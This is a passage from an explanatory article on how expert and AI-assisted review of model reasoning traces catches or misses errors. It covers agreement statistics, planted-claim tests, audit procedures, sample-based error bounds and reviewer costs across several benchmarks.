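| Task relevance | Address the question | 95.60% |
| Answer support | Give reasons that lead to the answer | 93.80% |
| No hallucination | Add no unsupported medical findings | 92.50% |
| No contradiction | Agree with itself and with the answer | 94.70% |
| Average | | 93.56% |

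The annotators disagreed most about the two criteria that require a close look at the image, visual grounding and hallucination.

### When only risky traces get three reviewers

Having three experts review every trace takes a lot of labour if most drafts are sound. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SecLog-Bench*, sent only doubtful traces to three reviewers. The task in their benchmark is to judge how far a cyberattack has got from a short stretch of logs from a simulated attack. In one example, a web request contains a command to print a server's file of user accounts, and the server returns a success code. That response shows only that the request arrived. A log from the machine itself shows that the command ran, and the network traffic contains what looks like the file. All three sources are needed to support the claim that the attack achieved a result.

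GPT-5.5 was given the correct stage of the attack for each of 216 stretches of log and drafted a reference trace for each. Claude Opus 4.7 then checked the drafts for problems such as missing evidence or inferences that the logs did not support. It could not rewrite or approve traces, but its warnings raised the priority of risky traces. A person checked every trace on a screen that showed the evidence, the draft and Claude's comments. If the stage was unclear, the evidence weak or the risk high, three reviewers examined the trace.

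The saving depends on good warnings, since a faulty trace that looks harmless gets only one human check.

### When reviewers work in layers

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built the DeltaBench dataset from 1,236 traces averaging 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, so that annotators could judge one subtask at a time. Each trace had three annotators and two junior reviewers, and five other specialists spot-checked traces across the dataset.

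The annotators came from a group of contractors and two outside suppliers. Each of these three sources received its own part of the data, with some deliberate overlap. The researchers compared the overlapping parts to see whether one source was applying the instructions differently, and they required revisions if consistency was too low. Spot checks can similarly expose a mistake that an annotator keeps making, though they are unlikely to catch an isolated one.

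DeltaBench's annotators also had a reason to keep looking for errors, because the researchers had selected traces whose final answers were probably wrong. People who review mostly sound drafts may stop expecting errors after the first hundred.

### What another reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer has a 0.6 chance of catching an unsupported claim and they work independently. If either of two reviewers can block the trace, the claim gets through only when both miss it, so the false pass rate is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With three reviewers, it is 0.4³ = 0.064.

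Reviewers also reject good traces by mistake. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of good traces, requiring all three to approve keeps 0.95³, or 85.7%, of them. The table compares this rule with the others, assuming that each faulty trace has one unsupported claim and that the third reviewer is no better than the first two.

| Rule | Faulty traces approved | Good traces kept |
|---|---|---|
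| One reviewer | 40% | 95% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 16% | 90.3% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 6.4% | 85.7% |
| Two reviewers, a third decides if they disagree | 35.2% | 99.3% |

Under the rule in the last row, a faulty trace passes if both reviewers miss the faulty claim (0.16), or if they disagree (0.48) and the third also misses it (0.4). The total is 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.352, only slightly below the 0.4 for a single reviewer. Adding a third reviewer who is no more accurate than the first two mainly keeps good traces from being rejected over mistaken objections.

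In practice, the third reviewer should do better than the first two because they are more senior and know which claim is in dispute. If they settle 90% of disputes correctly, the false pass rate drops to 0.208. It can't drop below 0.16, because nobody calls the third reviewer when the first two have missed the same claim.

Selective review can pass fewer faulty traces than having two people read every trace, if the warnings are reliable. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 80% of faulty traces, three people must all approve each flagged trace, and one person checks each of the rest. If each person independently passes 40% of the faulty traces they read, the false pass rate is 0.8 × 0.064 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.131, compared with 0.16 when two people read everything. If the AI reviewer flags only half of the faulty traces, the rate rises to 0.232.

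Requiring every reviewer's approval can reject many sound traces when traces are long. A reviewer who wrongly objects to only 1% of claims would object to something in 18% of sound 20-claim traces. With three such reviewers, 45% of sound traces would draw at least one mistaken objection. For long traces, it makes more sense to settle each disputed claim and keep the rest than to reject the whole trace. Objections then take time to resolve, but the project doesn't lose good data.

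### Errors that every reviewer misses

The calculations so far assume that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's, which is optimistic because reviewers often read the same fluent draft, look at the same slice of a scan and have learned their subject from the same textbooks. If the slice doesn't show the lesion that contradicts a claim, a third reviewer looking at that slice won't find it either.

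Suppose one unsupported claim in ten is invisible to everyone, and average detection stays at 0.6. Each reviewer must then catch two thirds of the visible ones, since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. If all must approve, the false pass rate with two reviewers is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)² = 0.20

and with three it is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)³ = 0.133.

| Reviewers who must all approve | False pass rate, unrelated misses | False pass rate, one error in ten invisible |
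|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.104 |

Adding more reviewers cannot bring the rate below 0.10. The two columns are identical for one reviewer, so a project that measures its reviewers only one at a time would not anticipate the problem.

Even a weak correlation between reviewers' misses can raise the false pass rate. If two reviewers each miss an error with probability m, and their misses have correlation r, both miss it with probability m² + r × m × (1 − m). With m = 0.4, a correlation of one sixth raises the false pass rate from 0.16 to 0.20.

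The remedy is to vary what reviewers know and see. *MedCTA* does this to some extent by combining technical annotators with clinicians, as does *Sci-MMR* by pairing a field expert with someone experienced in reading scientific figures. Giving the second reviewer the full scan would expose some errors that even a third reviewer would miss if shown only the slice chosen for the first.

### Cohen's kappa

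Projects rarely know their false pass rate, because measuring it requires errors that someone has already identified. They usually report how often reviewers agreed. A bare percentage can mislead when reviewers approve nearly everything, as the two students with the time-series cards did. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

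Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer uses each verdict. If two reviewers each call 95% of claims supported, they would both say "supported" by chance in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both say "unsupported" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. If they actually agree on 92% of claims, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only about 0.16.

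*SecLog-Bench* reports nearly the same percentage with a much higher kappa. The table below adds chance agreement, worked out from the other two figures.

| Comparison | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecLog-Bench*, two reviewers' labels for the stage of the attack | 91.67% | about 25% | 0.89 |
| *SecLog-Bench*, AI-assisted workflow and human consensus on the traces | 92.13% | about 51% | 0.84 |
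| *SciGen-Verifier*, three experts judging 300 samples | 98.3% | about 90% | 0.83 |
| Invented example, 95% of claims called supported | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

The stage labels have the lowest agreement but the highest kappa because there are four of them, in equal numbers, so guessing rarely produces a match. The experts in *SciGen-Verifier* agreed on 98.3% of cases, but because chance agreement was near 90%, their kappa is slightly lower than in *SecLog-Bench*, where agreement was 92.13%. A reader needs both the percentage and kappa, as well as how often the reviewers said no.

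Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to more than two raters. Zhang and colleagues used it to measure agreement among three AI models that read 1,000 medical traces, without the image or the final answer, and inferred which option each trace supported. The models could also reply that the reasoning was insufficient. They used the five possible verdicts about equally often, so chance agreement was 20.0%. Average agreement between pairs was 89.9%, which gives a kappa of (0.899 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200) = 0.874. Reading traces this way is also a useful check in itself, because a trace doesn't adequately support its answer if someone who doesn't know the answer can't infer it from the trace.

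For the two blind annotators who judged the five medical criteria, kappa averaged 0.822, ranging from 0.768 for visual grounding to 0.872 for task relevance. On visual grounding, 91.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.768 imply chance agreement of about 62%, which is what we would expect if each annotator failed about a quarter of the traces (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). The same calculation gives failure rates of 22–24% for the other criteria. Yet these were final traces, which the students had supposedly sent back until they met all five criteria. The students may have approved many traces that didn't meet them, or the annotators may have been stricter.

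Such estimates are rough. For the reference answers in *Sci-MMR*, 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.87 suggest that each reviewer wanted to revise about a fifth of them, but the project changed 24 of 235, about a tenth. First verdicts can be harsher than final outcomes, and the published figures are rounded. Still, the medical result is a reason to want the actual pass rates from a blind second review as well as the agreement.

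### Why agreement is not accuracy

Kappa corrects for agreement due to guessing, but not for agreement due to shared mistakes. For example, suppose two reviewers check 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. Each reviewer catches 30 of the 50 and never objects to a supported claim. The table compares three ways their verdicts could be related.

| How the reviewers' verdicts are related | Agreement | Kappa | Unsupported claims that both approve |
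|---|---|---|---|
| They work blind and their misses are unrelated | 97.6% | 0.59 | 8 |
| The second copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time | 98.8% | 0.79 | 14 |
| They miss exactly the same claims | 100% | 1.00 | 20 |

Each reviewer has the same accuracy in all three cases, but the pair lets more errors through as agreement and kappa rise. The independent pair disagrees on 24 of the 50 unsupported claims, and each disagreement is a chance to catch an error. The pair with perfect agreement lets through as many errors as one reviewer would alone.

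A low kappa is still informative, because when two reviewers contradict each other on a factual question, at least one is wrong. The cause may be vague instructions. When Zhang and colleagues first had a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, apply the five criteria, its judgments matched human labels 83.90% of the time. They then rewrote its instructions, guided by 2,000 labelled examples, and agreement on 1,000 other examples rose to 96.34% with no change to the model itself. Its judgments now matched human labels more often than the two blind annotators had agreed with each other, though on different samples. The new instructions brought its judgments closer to the labellers', including any mistakes the labellers made consistently, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the model reads medical images better than they do.

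Discarding difficult cases also raises agreement. To test its automatic graders, *SciGen-Verifier* had three experts label 300 samples and used only those on which all three agreed as the reference. The grader for explanations matched this reference 95.3% of the time. It might have done worse on the samples the experts disagreed on, which are the ones a project would most want help with.

### Blind and sequential review

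Reviewers can work blind, each giving a verdict before seeing anyone else's, or in sequence, with the second starting from the first's decision. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used sequential review in *LiveClin* for exam questions based on published medical cases. One physician assessed each question, and a second inspected the assessment. If they disagreed, the question went back to the first physician until they reached a consensus. They disagreed in 8.7% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign of high agreement.

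That figure probably makes the process look better than it is. The inspecting physician knew what a colleague had concluded, and it is easier to agree with a reasonable verdict than to work through the case again. The middle row of the table above shows the effect. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time, recorded disagreements fall from 24 to 12, so the process looks more reliable even though false passes rise from 8 to 14.

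Advice from an AI reviewer may have a similar effect. In a test on 200 case reports, *LiveClin*'s physicians passed 93.0% of questions without an AI audit and 89.5% with one. They passed 98.4% of the questions that the AI had approved. The audit may have helped physicians notice subtle flaws, as the researchers believe, but physicians who deferred to the AI would produce the same pattern. Recording a verdict before opening the audit, as the screening experts did before reading the model's reasoning, would help distinguish these explanations.

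The 92.13% agreement in *SecLog-Bench* has the same limitation, because the people who confirmed the traces could see Claude's comments. The figure compares the AI-assisted workflow's provisional decisions with the human consensus, so it doesn't measure how often two independent experts agree. In another part of the project, people judged the tested models' reasoning without seeing the automatic graders' output. Their verdicts matched the grading system's in 89.20% of 352 cases (kappa 0.78). The two tasks are different, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the influence of Claude's comments.

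Blind review can't repair a trace on its own, because two experts who separately rewrite the same faulty claim will produce two versions, and someone then has to choose one and check it. Sequential review is better suited to repairs, and the students used it for the texts about scientific drawings. It also lets the second reviewer concentrate on what has changed.

Reviewers can judge independently and still agree on a final wording if the project stores their separate verdicts before they compare notes. They then rewrite what needs rewriting and pass the new wording to someone who did not write it. *Sci-MMR* comes close to this. Its senior reviewers saw the field experts' evidence statements but not the experts' decisions, and the project kept every version from the first draft to the final consensus. An auditor can therefore still see which reviewer objected to a claim, even after the reviewers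 have agreed on new wording.

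## How often expert reviewers miss errors

Agreement rates measure how consistent reviewers are, but not how many unsupported claims they approve. Estimating that requires comparing their verdicts with something more reliable. Project staff can hide planted test claims, whose correct verdicts they already know, among the ordinary ones, or have someone recheck a sample of approved traces.

### Planted claims and repeat reviews

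Suppose a project plants 20 unsupported claims in the traces a reviewer checks, and the reviewer catches 12. The estimated false pass rate is 8 in 20, or 40%, but with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If the reviewer caught the same share of 120 planted claims, the range would narrow to about 31–49%.

The share of planted claims that are unsupported also affects a reviewer's score. A reviewer who catches 60% of unsupported claims and correctly passes 95% of supported ones would score 67% on a test where four fifths of the claims are unsupported, but 88% on a test where only one fifth are. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the rates for each kind of mistake.

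Like the artificial errors in *ToolHACE*, planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own, so Yeadon and colleagues collected only natural errors.

A repeat review looks for real errors, but the second reviewer will miss some too. If an auditor rechecks 1,000 approved claims and finds 12 unsupported ones, then at least 12 are unsupported, assuming the auditor is right about them. If the auditor catches 60% of errors, the total would be about 20. The project can estimate the auditor's catch rate by planting test claims in the audit as well.

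### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used planted claims to test how well specialists check research reports written by AI agents. The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in their area. Each wrote six research questions, then picked the three of the resulting reports that they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies only about five specialists.

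The researchers sampled about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were central to its argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Specialists had to label each claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. They knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The planted claims made up about a quarter of all items, and roughly four in five of these claims were unsupported. The researchers made the unsupported ones by altering real sentences from the reports to imitate errors they had seen AI agents make.

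| Kind of error | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Credits one finding about resistance genes to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two names |
| Analysing evidence | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One in every 300 cells |
| Generalising | Persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores | Persistence was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence |

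For the supported claims, the researchers chose sentences that made a narrow factual statement and cited a source. A model and then a person confirmed that the source supported each statement. After the study, the specialists saw how the researchers had made the planted claims and agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts.

Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the planted claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence in their verdicts. Of the 143 planted claims in the test set, 120 were unsupported, so marking every one "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The specialists had no way of knowing this, and only 27.0% of the ordinary claims around the planted ones turned out to be unsupported.

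Huang and colleagues do not report how the specialists' 56 mistakes on planted claims divide between supported and unsupported claims. If the specialists got all 23 supported claims wrong, they passed 33 of the 120 unsupported ones, or 28%. If they got every supported claim right, they passed 56 of the 120, or 47%. The false pass rate was therefore between 28% and 47%, a range that includes the 40% assumed in the previous section's calculations.

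This task is harder than comparing a claim with one tool output. The specialists had to find the evidence themselves, judge which papers to trust and combine their findings, and a difficult claim could take hours. A reviewer who checks "the lesion measures 2.3 cm" can follow a locator to the measurement. Most reviewers of traces should therefore do better than 60.8% on simple values, though perhaps not on conclusions that require outside knowledge.

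In the study's pilot, researchers who specialised in one area of language models were slower and made more errors on reports about a neighbouring area. Annotators also concentrated less well after the first several claims in a report. Senior academics had broader expertise than doctoral students but were often less familiar with fine details. A project that assigns traces by broad field, such as "radiology" or "physics", may therefore overestimate how much its reviewers know about a particular case.

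### Audit-then-score

In the next stage, the specialists reviewed AI agents' verdicts on the same claims. Huang and colleagues call the procedure audit-then-score:

1. An agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons and evidence.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current one, a specialist compares the arguments on both sides.
3. If the agent's argument is stronger, the specialist changes the verdict.
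4. Only then do the researchers score the agent, using the revised verdicts.

The process can then restart with a better agent. The researchers ran three such audits after the first round of unaided work. The table shows the specialists' accuracy on the planted claims and each agent's accuracy on the whole test set.

| Round | Agent | Specialists, planted claims | Agent, whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
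| 0 | None | 60.8% | – |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 83.4% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 87.2% |

DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent, searches for relevant documents, asks follow-up questions about each one, and searches again if it still doesn't have enough evidence.

By the end, the specialists misjudged 13 of the 143 planted claims, so they passed at most 11% of the unsupported ones. The gain in the last round was 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.9), so it probably wasn't just due to which reports were sampled.

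Changing a verdict only when a second AI agent agreed with the specialist made little difference. It raised round 2 accuracy from 86% to 88% but lowered final accuracy from 90.9% to 90.2%.

### Do experts audit better than they label?

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-shot labellers. The experts' verdicts clearly improved, but this was partly because the agents supplied new evidence and were often right when the experts were wrong.

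The paper groups the planted claims by who was right before and after an audit. Its totals match the first audit, and the table below gives its percentages as numbers of claims.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist right after the audit | Specialist wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

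The specialists began with 87 correct verdicts and ended with 115, a gain of 28. The agent alone had 104. Replacing the specialists' verdicts with the agent's would therefore have added 17 correct verdicts, and the specialists' judgement accounts for the other 11.

The specialists were fairly good at judging the agents' objections. They disagreed with the agent on 63 planted claims and settled 51 of them correctly (81%), whereas always siding with the agent would have settled 40 correctly. They kept their verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent wrong, but they also rejected a correct objection in 8 of the other 40. The researchers had told them that both the agents and their own earlier verdicts contained mistakes, which may have encouraged them to look at the evidence.

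The specialists and the agent agreed on the remaining 80 claims, and both were wrong about 16 of them. The audit corrected none of these errors because, like adjudication, it covers only disagreements. Catching them therefore requires also sampling claims that both have passed.

The specialists' contribution is harder to separate from the agents' in the later rounds. The agents' scores on the whole test set are not directly comparable with the specialists' scores on planted claims. The agents' scores may also be too high, because the final verdicts include changes the agents proposed. But the agents were improving quickly, and a better agent would have raised the specialists' score even if the specialists were no better at auditing.

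The researchers also had AI agents audit each other. In every pairing, the result was more accurate on planted claims than the audited agent had been alone, and which agent did the auditing, the stronger or the weaker, made little difference. They infer that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. If so, much of the specialists' improvement may have come from comparing two sets of evidence, which would help almost any competent auditor.

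Repeated exposure is another possible cause. The specialists reviewed the same reports over several rounds, and from round 2 they had to write down their reasons for changing a verdict. Someone who rereads a claim after a break may notice a swapped name without any help. To measure this effect, a second group would have to recheck the disputed claims for the same length of time without seeing an agent's argument.

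About a month later, the specialists judged the ordinary claims again and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. They could see all the agents' verdicts and reasons, so the figure is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. In the earlier pilot, second annotators who knew the subject less well than the first often deferred to the first annotator's verdict.

The study therefore supports a practical recommendation more strongly than a general claim about human ability. Experts who have recorded their own verdict do better when they then see a reasoned objection with evidence, though the size of the improvement depends on who or what is objecting.

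### Agreement on where the error is

Reviewers who agree that a trace contains an error may have different errors in mind. Someone repairing the trace may then correct the wrong step and leave the false one in place.

Before labelling their physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators read the same 18 traces. The annotators had worked examples and a training video. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed.

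| Question | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step contains the first error, to within one step? | 0.643 |
| Which exact step contains the first error? | 0.434 |

The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then drops it. For the main study, the researchers decided to count false statements made while trying an approach as errors, but not the choice of an unsuitable approach. For example, a model that tries conservation of energy and then abandons it has made an error only if it applied the principle incorrectly.

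The main study compared physicists with a panel of two AI models, which had debated each trace over several rounds. Among the traces that both had labelled, the physicists and the panel agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

If one reviewer puts the first error in a trace at step 5 and another puts it at step 9, they disagree about step 5. Either the first reviewer raised a false alarm or the second missed an error. A project that records only whether a trace contains an error counts these two reviewers as agreeing.

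Longer traces make the problem worse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 runs, averaging 156 steps, in which AI agents had failed at tasks such as planning a trip or fixing software. The annotators, 22 graduate students in computer science, had to find the earliest decisive error in each run that was never repaired. Across 310 pairs of independent annotations, the two answers matched exactly in 40.3% of pairs, were within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

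One trip-planning run shows why the source of an error is so hard to find. At step 73, an agent began recording nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities budget but left the lodging total unchanged. The wrong total appears in several places, so a reader who notices it has to work back through the run to find where the error began.

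The two projects also asked different questions. The students had to find the decisive error, so they needed to judge whether a step contributed to the failure as well as whether it was false. Yeadon and colleagues asked only for the first false step because they expected judgements about causes to be less reliable. The similarity between the figures for exact steps, 43.4% and 40.3%, is therefore partly a coincidence.

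In trace review, reviewers should find it easier to agree when claims have locators, because they judge one claim at a time and don't have to search for the step where an argument went wrong. A reviewer who finds a false conclusion still has to search for that step to decide which claims to change.

### What a machine's verdict changes

Many review screens show an automated assessment next to the trace. It is hard to tell whether seeing the assessment helps reviewers find errors or only makes them more likely to agree with it, as with the AI audit in *LiveClin*.

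*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) includes a study with clinicians that gives some idea of how reviewers respond to confidence scores. The system, GLEAN, has a language model judge whether each step of an AI agent's diagnosis fits clinical guidelines, then converts these judgements into a probability that the diagnosis is right. In one example, this probability fell to 0.5 after a physical examination that did not match the guidelines, and rose again after laboratory results and a CT scan.

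Three clinicians reviewed 50 traces of three to eight steps, with confidence and uncertainty scores shown at every step. They marked the first error and rated the scores. They gave GLEAN 4.67 out of 5 for overall usefulness and 4.12 for clinical utility, and one commented that the scores "were useful to know where to review". Their agreement on diagnostic errors was high, with a kappa of 0.78.

The clinicians always saw the scores, so the study cannot show how the scores affected their reviews. They may have agreed because the errors were clear, or because all three looked at the step where the confidence dropped. The study also did not measure whether they marked the errors correctly. Testing both would require some clinicians to review the same traces without scores, and a reliable record of where the errors were.

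Like the red marks in ReasonDiag, the scores could also lead reviewers to skim whatever looks safe. In a separate test, half of the AI agents' diagnoses were wrong. The version of GLEAN that used three guidelines per case ranked the diagnoses by confidence, and 12.7% to 16.8% of those in the more confident half were still wrong, depending on the model. Clinicians who skimmed that half could miss those errors.

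Yeadon and colleagues tested a similar influence on language models. They asked eight models to check the physics solutions for false steps, with and without the correct answer. Among faulty solutions with a wrong answer, the share that the models flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points when they were given the correct answer. Among faulty solutions with the right answer, there was no sign of improvement (a change of −8.3 points, with a confidence interval from −19.6 to +3.0). Faulty drafts that have passed an answer filter all have the right answer, so knowing it may be of little use to someone reviewing them.

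The researchers then told seven of the models that the wrong answers reached by faulty solutions were correct. The share of faulty solutions that the models flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. The researchers also gave these models wrong reference answers for sound solutions. The share they flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the models placed the supposed error somewhere in the middle of the reasoning.

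These checkers were models, and experts might be harder to mislead. In DeepFact, the specialists changed a correct verdict in only 4 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong. But those specialists had already committed to a verdict, and they saw the agent's reasons. The clinicians who saw GLEAN's scores had not committed to a verdict beforehand, and neither had the medical reviewers described earlier who received a draft together with the known answer.

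An AI verdict can be useful even if experts don't see it during their first review, because it shows which approved claims to recheck. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts with fact-checking experience judged claims in AI-written answers about the news. They agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.39. An AI judge flagged more than 200 claims that the experts had marked as true. Senior fact-checkers reviewed these claims and found that 60% were false or meaningfully ambiguous. One answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

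Not all of these were mistakes by the experts. They had instructions to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. Most of their disagreements with each other were about how strictly to apply this standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ on how many states that requires. The other 40% of the AI judge's flags were unjustified, so accepting every flag would have introduced many new errors.

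### When an audit finds nothing

A sample with no errors doesn't show that the whole collection is free of them. If a share p of the items are faulty, the probability that n independent items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 items is consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean items. If the audit finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

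*CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) is a dataset of 1,389 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 extracted from scientific papers. Each trace lays out the steps from earlier knowledge to a paper's new hypothesis, with a quotation from the paper for every step. Bouras checked a random sample of 150 traces, balanced across subject areas, and found no fabricated steps among the 678 they contained.

If the steps are independent, the upper bound on the share of fabricated steps is 3/678, or 0.44%. But steps from the same trace share a source paper and a model run, so one misreading of the paper could produce several fabricated steps. Counting traces is safer. With 150 clean traces, up to 2% of all traces could contain a fabricated step, or about 25 of the 1,239 that Bouras did not check.

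Both figures hold only if the auditor never misses a fabricated step. If the auditor catches only a fraction d of the faulty items, the bound becomes 3/(n × d).

| Clean sample | Bound if the auditor catches every error | Bound if the auditor catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 3% | 5% |
| 150 traces in *CrossTrace* | 2% | 3.3% |
| 678 steps in *CrossTrace*, if independent | 0.44% | 0.74% |
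| 3,000 items | 0.1% | 0.17% |

Nobody measured d for this audit. Bouras was the dataset's author and only annotator, and made the final judgements after automatic checks had compared the steps with the papers. The paper warns of confirmation bias. In another part of the project, Bouras rated hypotheses written by a trained model, averaging 3.10 out of 5 for overall quality, while three independent experts averaged 3.84 on a different sample. This suggests that Bouras was not an especially generous judge, although rating a hypothesis is a different task from spotting an invented step.

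"Not fabricated" is also a fairly low standard. Bouras rated 41.0% of the quotations as only partly accurate, because they matched the paper's wording loosely or came from sections outside the extracted text. Anyone who needs every step to follow from its exact locator would want to recheck those quotations before using the traces.

### Errors that survived expert review

Brief expert review can miss errors, as the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* shows. Its developers designed its 2,500 roughly doctoral-level questions to be too difficult for the leading models of the time. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited 321 of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the audit used one of these agents together with independent experts. It found that peer-reviewed literature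 directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

These questions had already passed expert review, but the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how many errors careful experts would miss. It does show that "reviewed by experts" can mean very little unless a project also reports what the experts checked and how long they had.

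The error rate is disputed. The exam's developers later ran their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in this area, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counted. Physics has similar problems. The 16 defective answers that Yeadon and colleagues found among 99 questions came from the same exam. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One question, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, so a model that chose it would have been marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

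The developers' selection method probably made the errors more common. They wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly will appear wrong if the official answer is mistaken. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models give the official answer to 80% of the sound questions but never to the faulty ones. Out of 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones would pass the filter. The error rate would rise from 5% to 21% before any expert reviewed the questions.

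Projects that collect traces for hard questions face the same risk if they choose questions only because models get them wrong. Jiang and colleagues' medical project had some protection, because it favoured questions that GPT-5 got wrong without tools but right with them. A question with a mistaken answer could pass that filter only if GPT-5 gave the same mistaken answer when using tools.

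## What expert review costs and whether training benefits

A careful review of a long trace can take one to two hours. A team with thousands of traces has to decide which ones people will read and whether the trained model will improve enough to justify the expense.

### Hours per trace

For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked the errors in 148 traces from AI agents that searched the web or fixed software bugs. Marking took an average of 30 minutes for a web-search trace and 40 for a bug-fixing trace. Machine learning researchers then checked the annotations in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The annotators earned $12.66 per trace, or roughly $19 to $25 an hour. The per-trace figure apparently excludes pay for the researchers, whose checks took roughly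 70% of the time.

Checkers changed the annotations on 5.3% to 5.6% of the logged steps in a set of 63 traces, or about one step per trace. If those traces went through all four rounds, the checkers spent about 80 minutes per change. Deshpande and colleagues interpret the low rate of changes as high agreement, but the checkers were not blind.

Even two hours is too short to read all of such a trace. The shortest web-search log had about 21,000 tokens, perhaps 16,000 words, which would take an hour to read at ordinary speed. The average was about 287,000 tokens. Much of a raw log is presumably formatting and repeated text, but the annotators must still have skimmed. They also didn't look anything up outside the trace; doing so would have taken more time.

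Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) timed a similar job in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* Two annotators independently checked 20 records of AI agents that search the web and write research reports. The average record had 155 actions and 286 claims, so the set had about 8,800 items. One pass took each annotator 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per item. With two annotators and three rounds, the audit took 150 to 300 hours if every round covered every item, not counting the time they spent discussing disagreements.

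Ten to 20 seconds is very little time to compare a claim with a source, but the annotators mostly had an easier task. They audited an automatic evaluator, checking whether it had copied and split each record correctly, whether it had judged the agent's actions sensibly, and whether the errors it traced back to earlier errors really depended on them. Zhan and colleagues separately tested the comparison of claims with documents, using public fact-checking datasets. Their timing therefore probably underestimates how long reviewers need when they have to open the evidence behind every claim.

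| Project | Work included | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues, web search | Marking errors, four rounds of checking | About 110 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues, bug fixing | Marking errors, four rounds of checking | About 120 minutes |
| Zhan and colleagues | One pass by one annotator | 75–150 minutes |
| *MedCTA* | Building and checking the tool calls, without the clinicians' work | About 92 minutes |

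The medical traces took almost as long to review as records with hundreds of items, even though each trace had only two to four tool calls.

Reviewing 10,000 records once, at 1.25 to 2.5 hours each, would take 12,500 to 25,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 1,800 hours a year, so this is 7 to 14 years of work for one person. Having a second person independently review every record would double the total hours. At $20 an hour, one pass would cost $250,000 to $500,000, or $1.9 million to $3.75 million if the work needed a specialist doctor at, say, $150 an hour.

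### Longer traces

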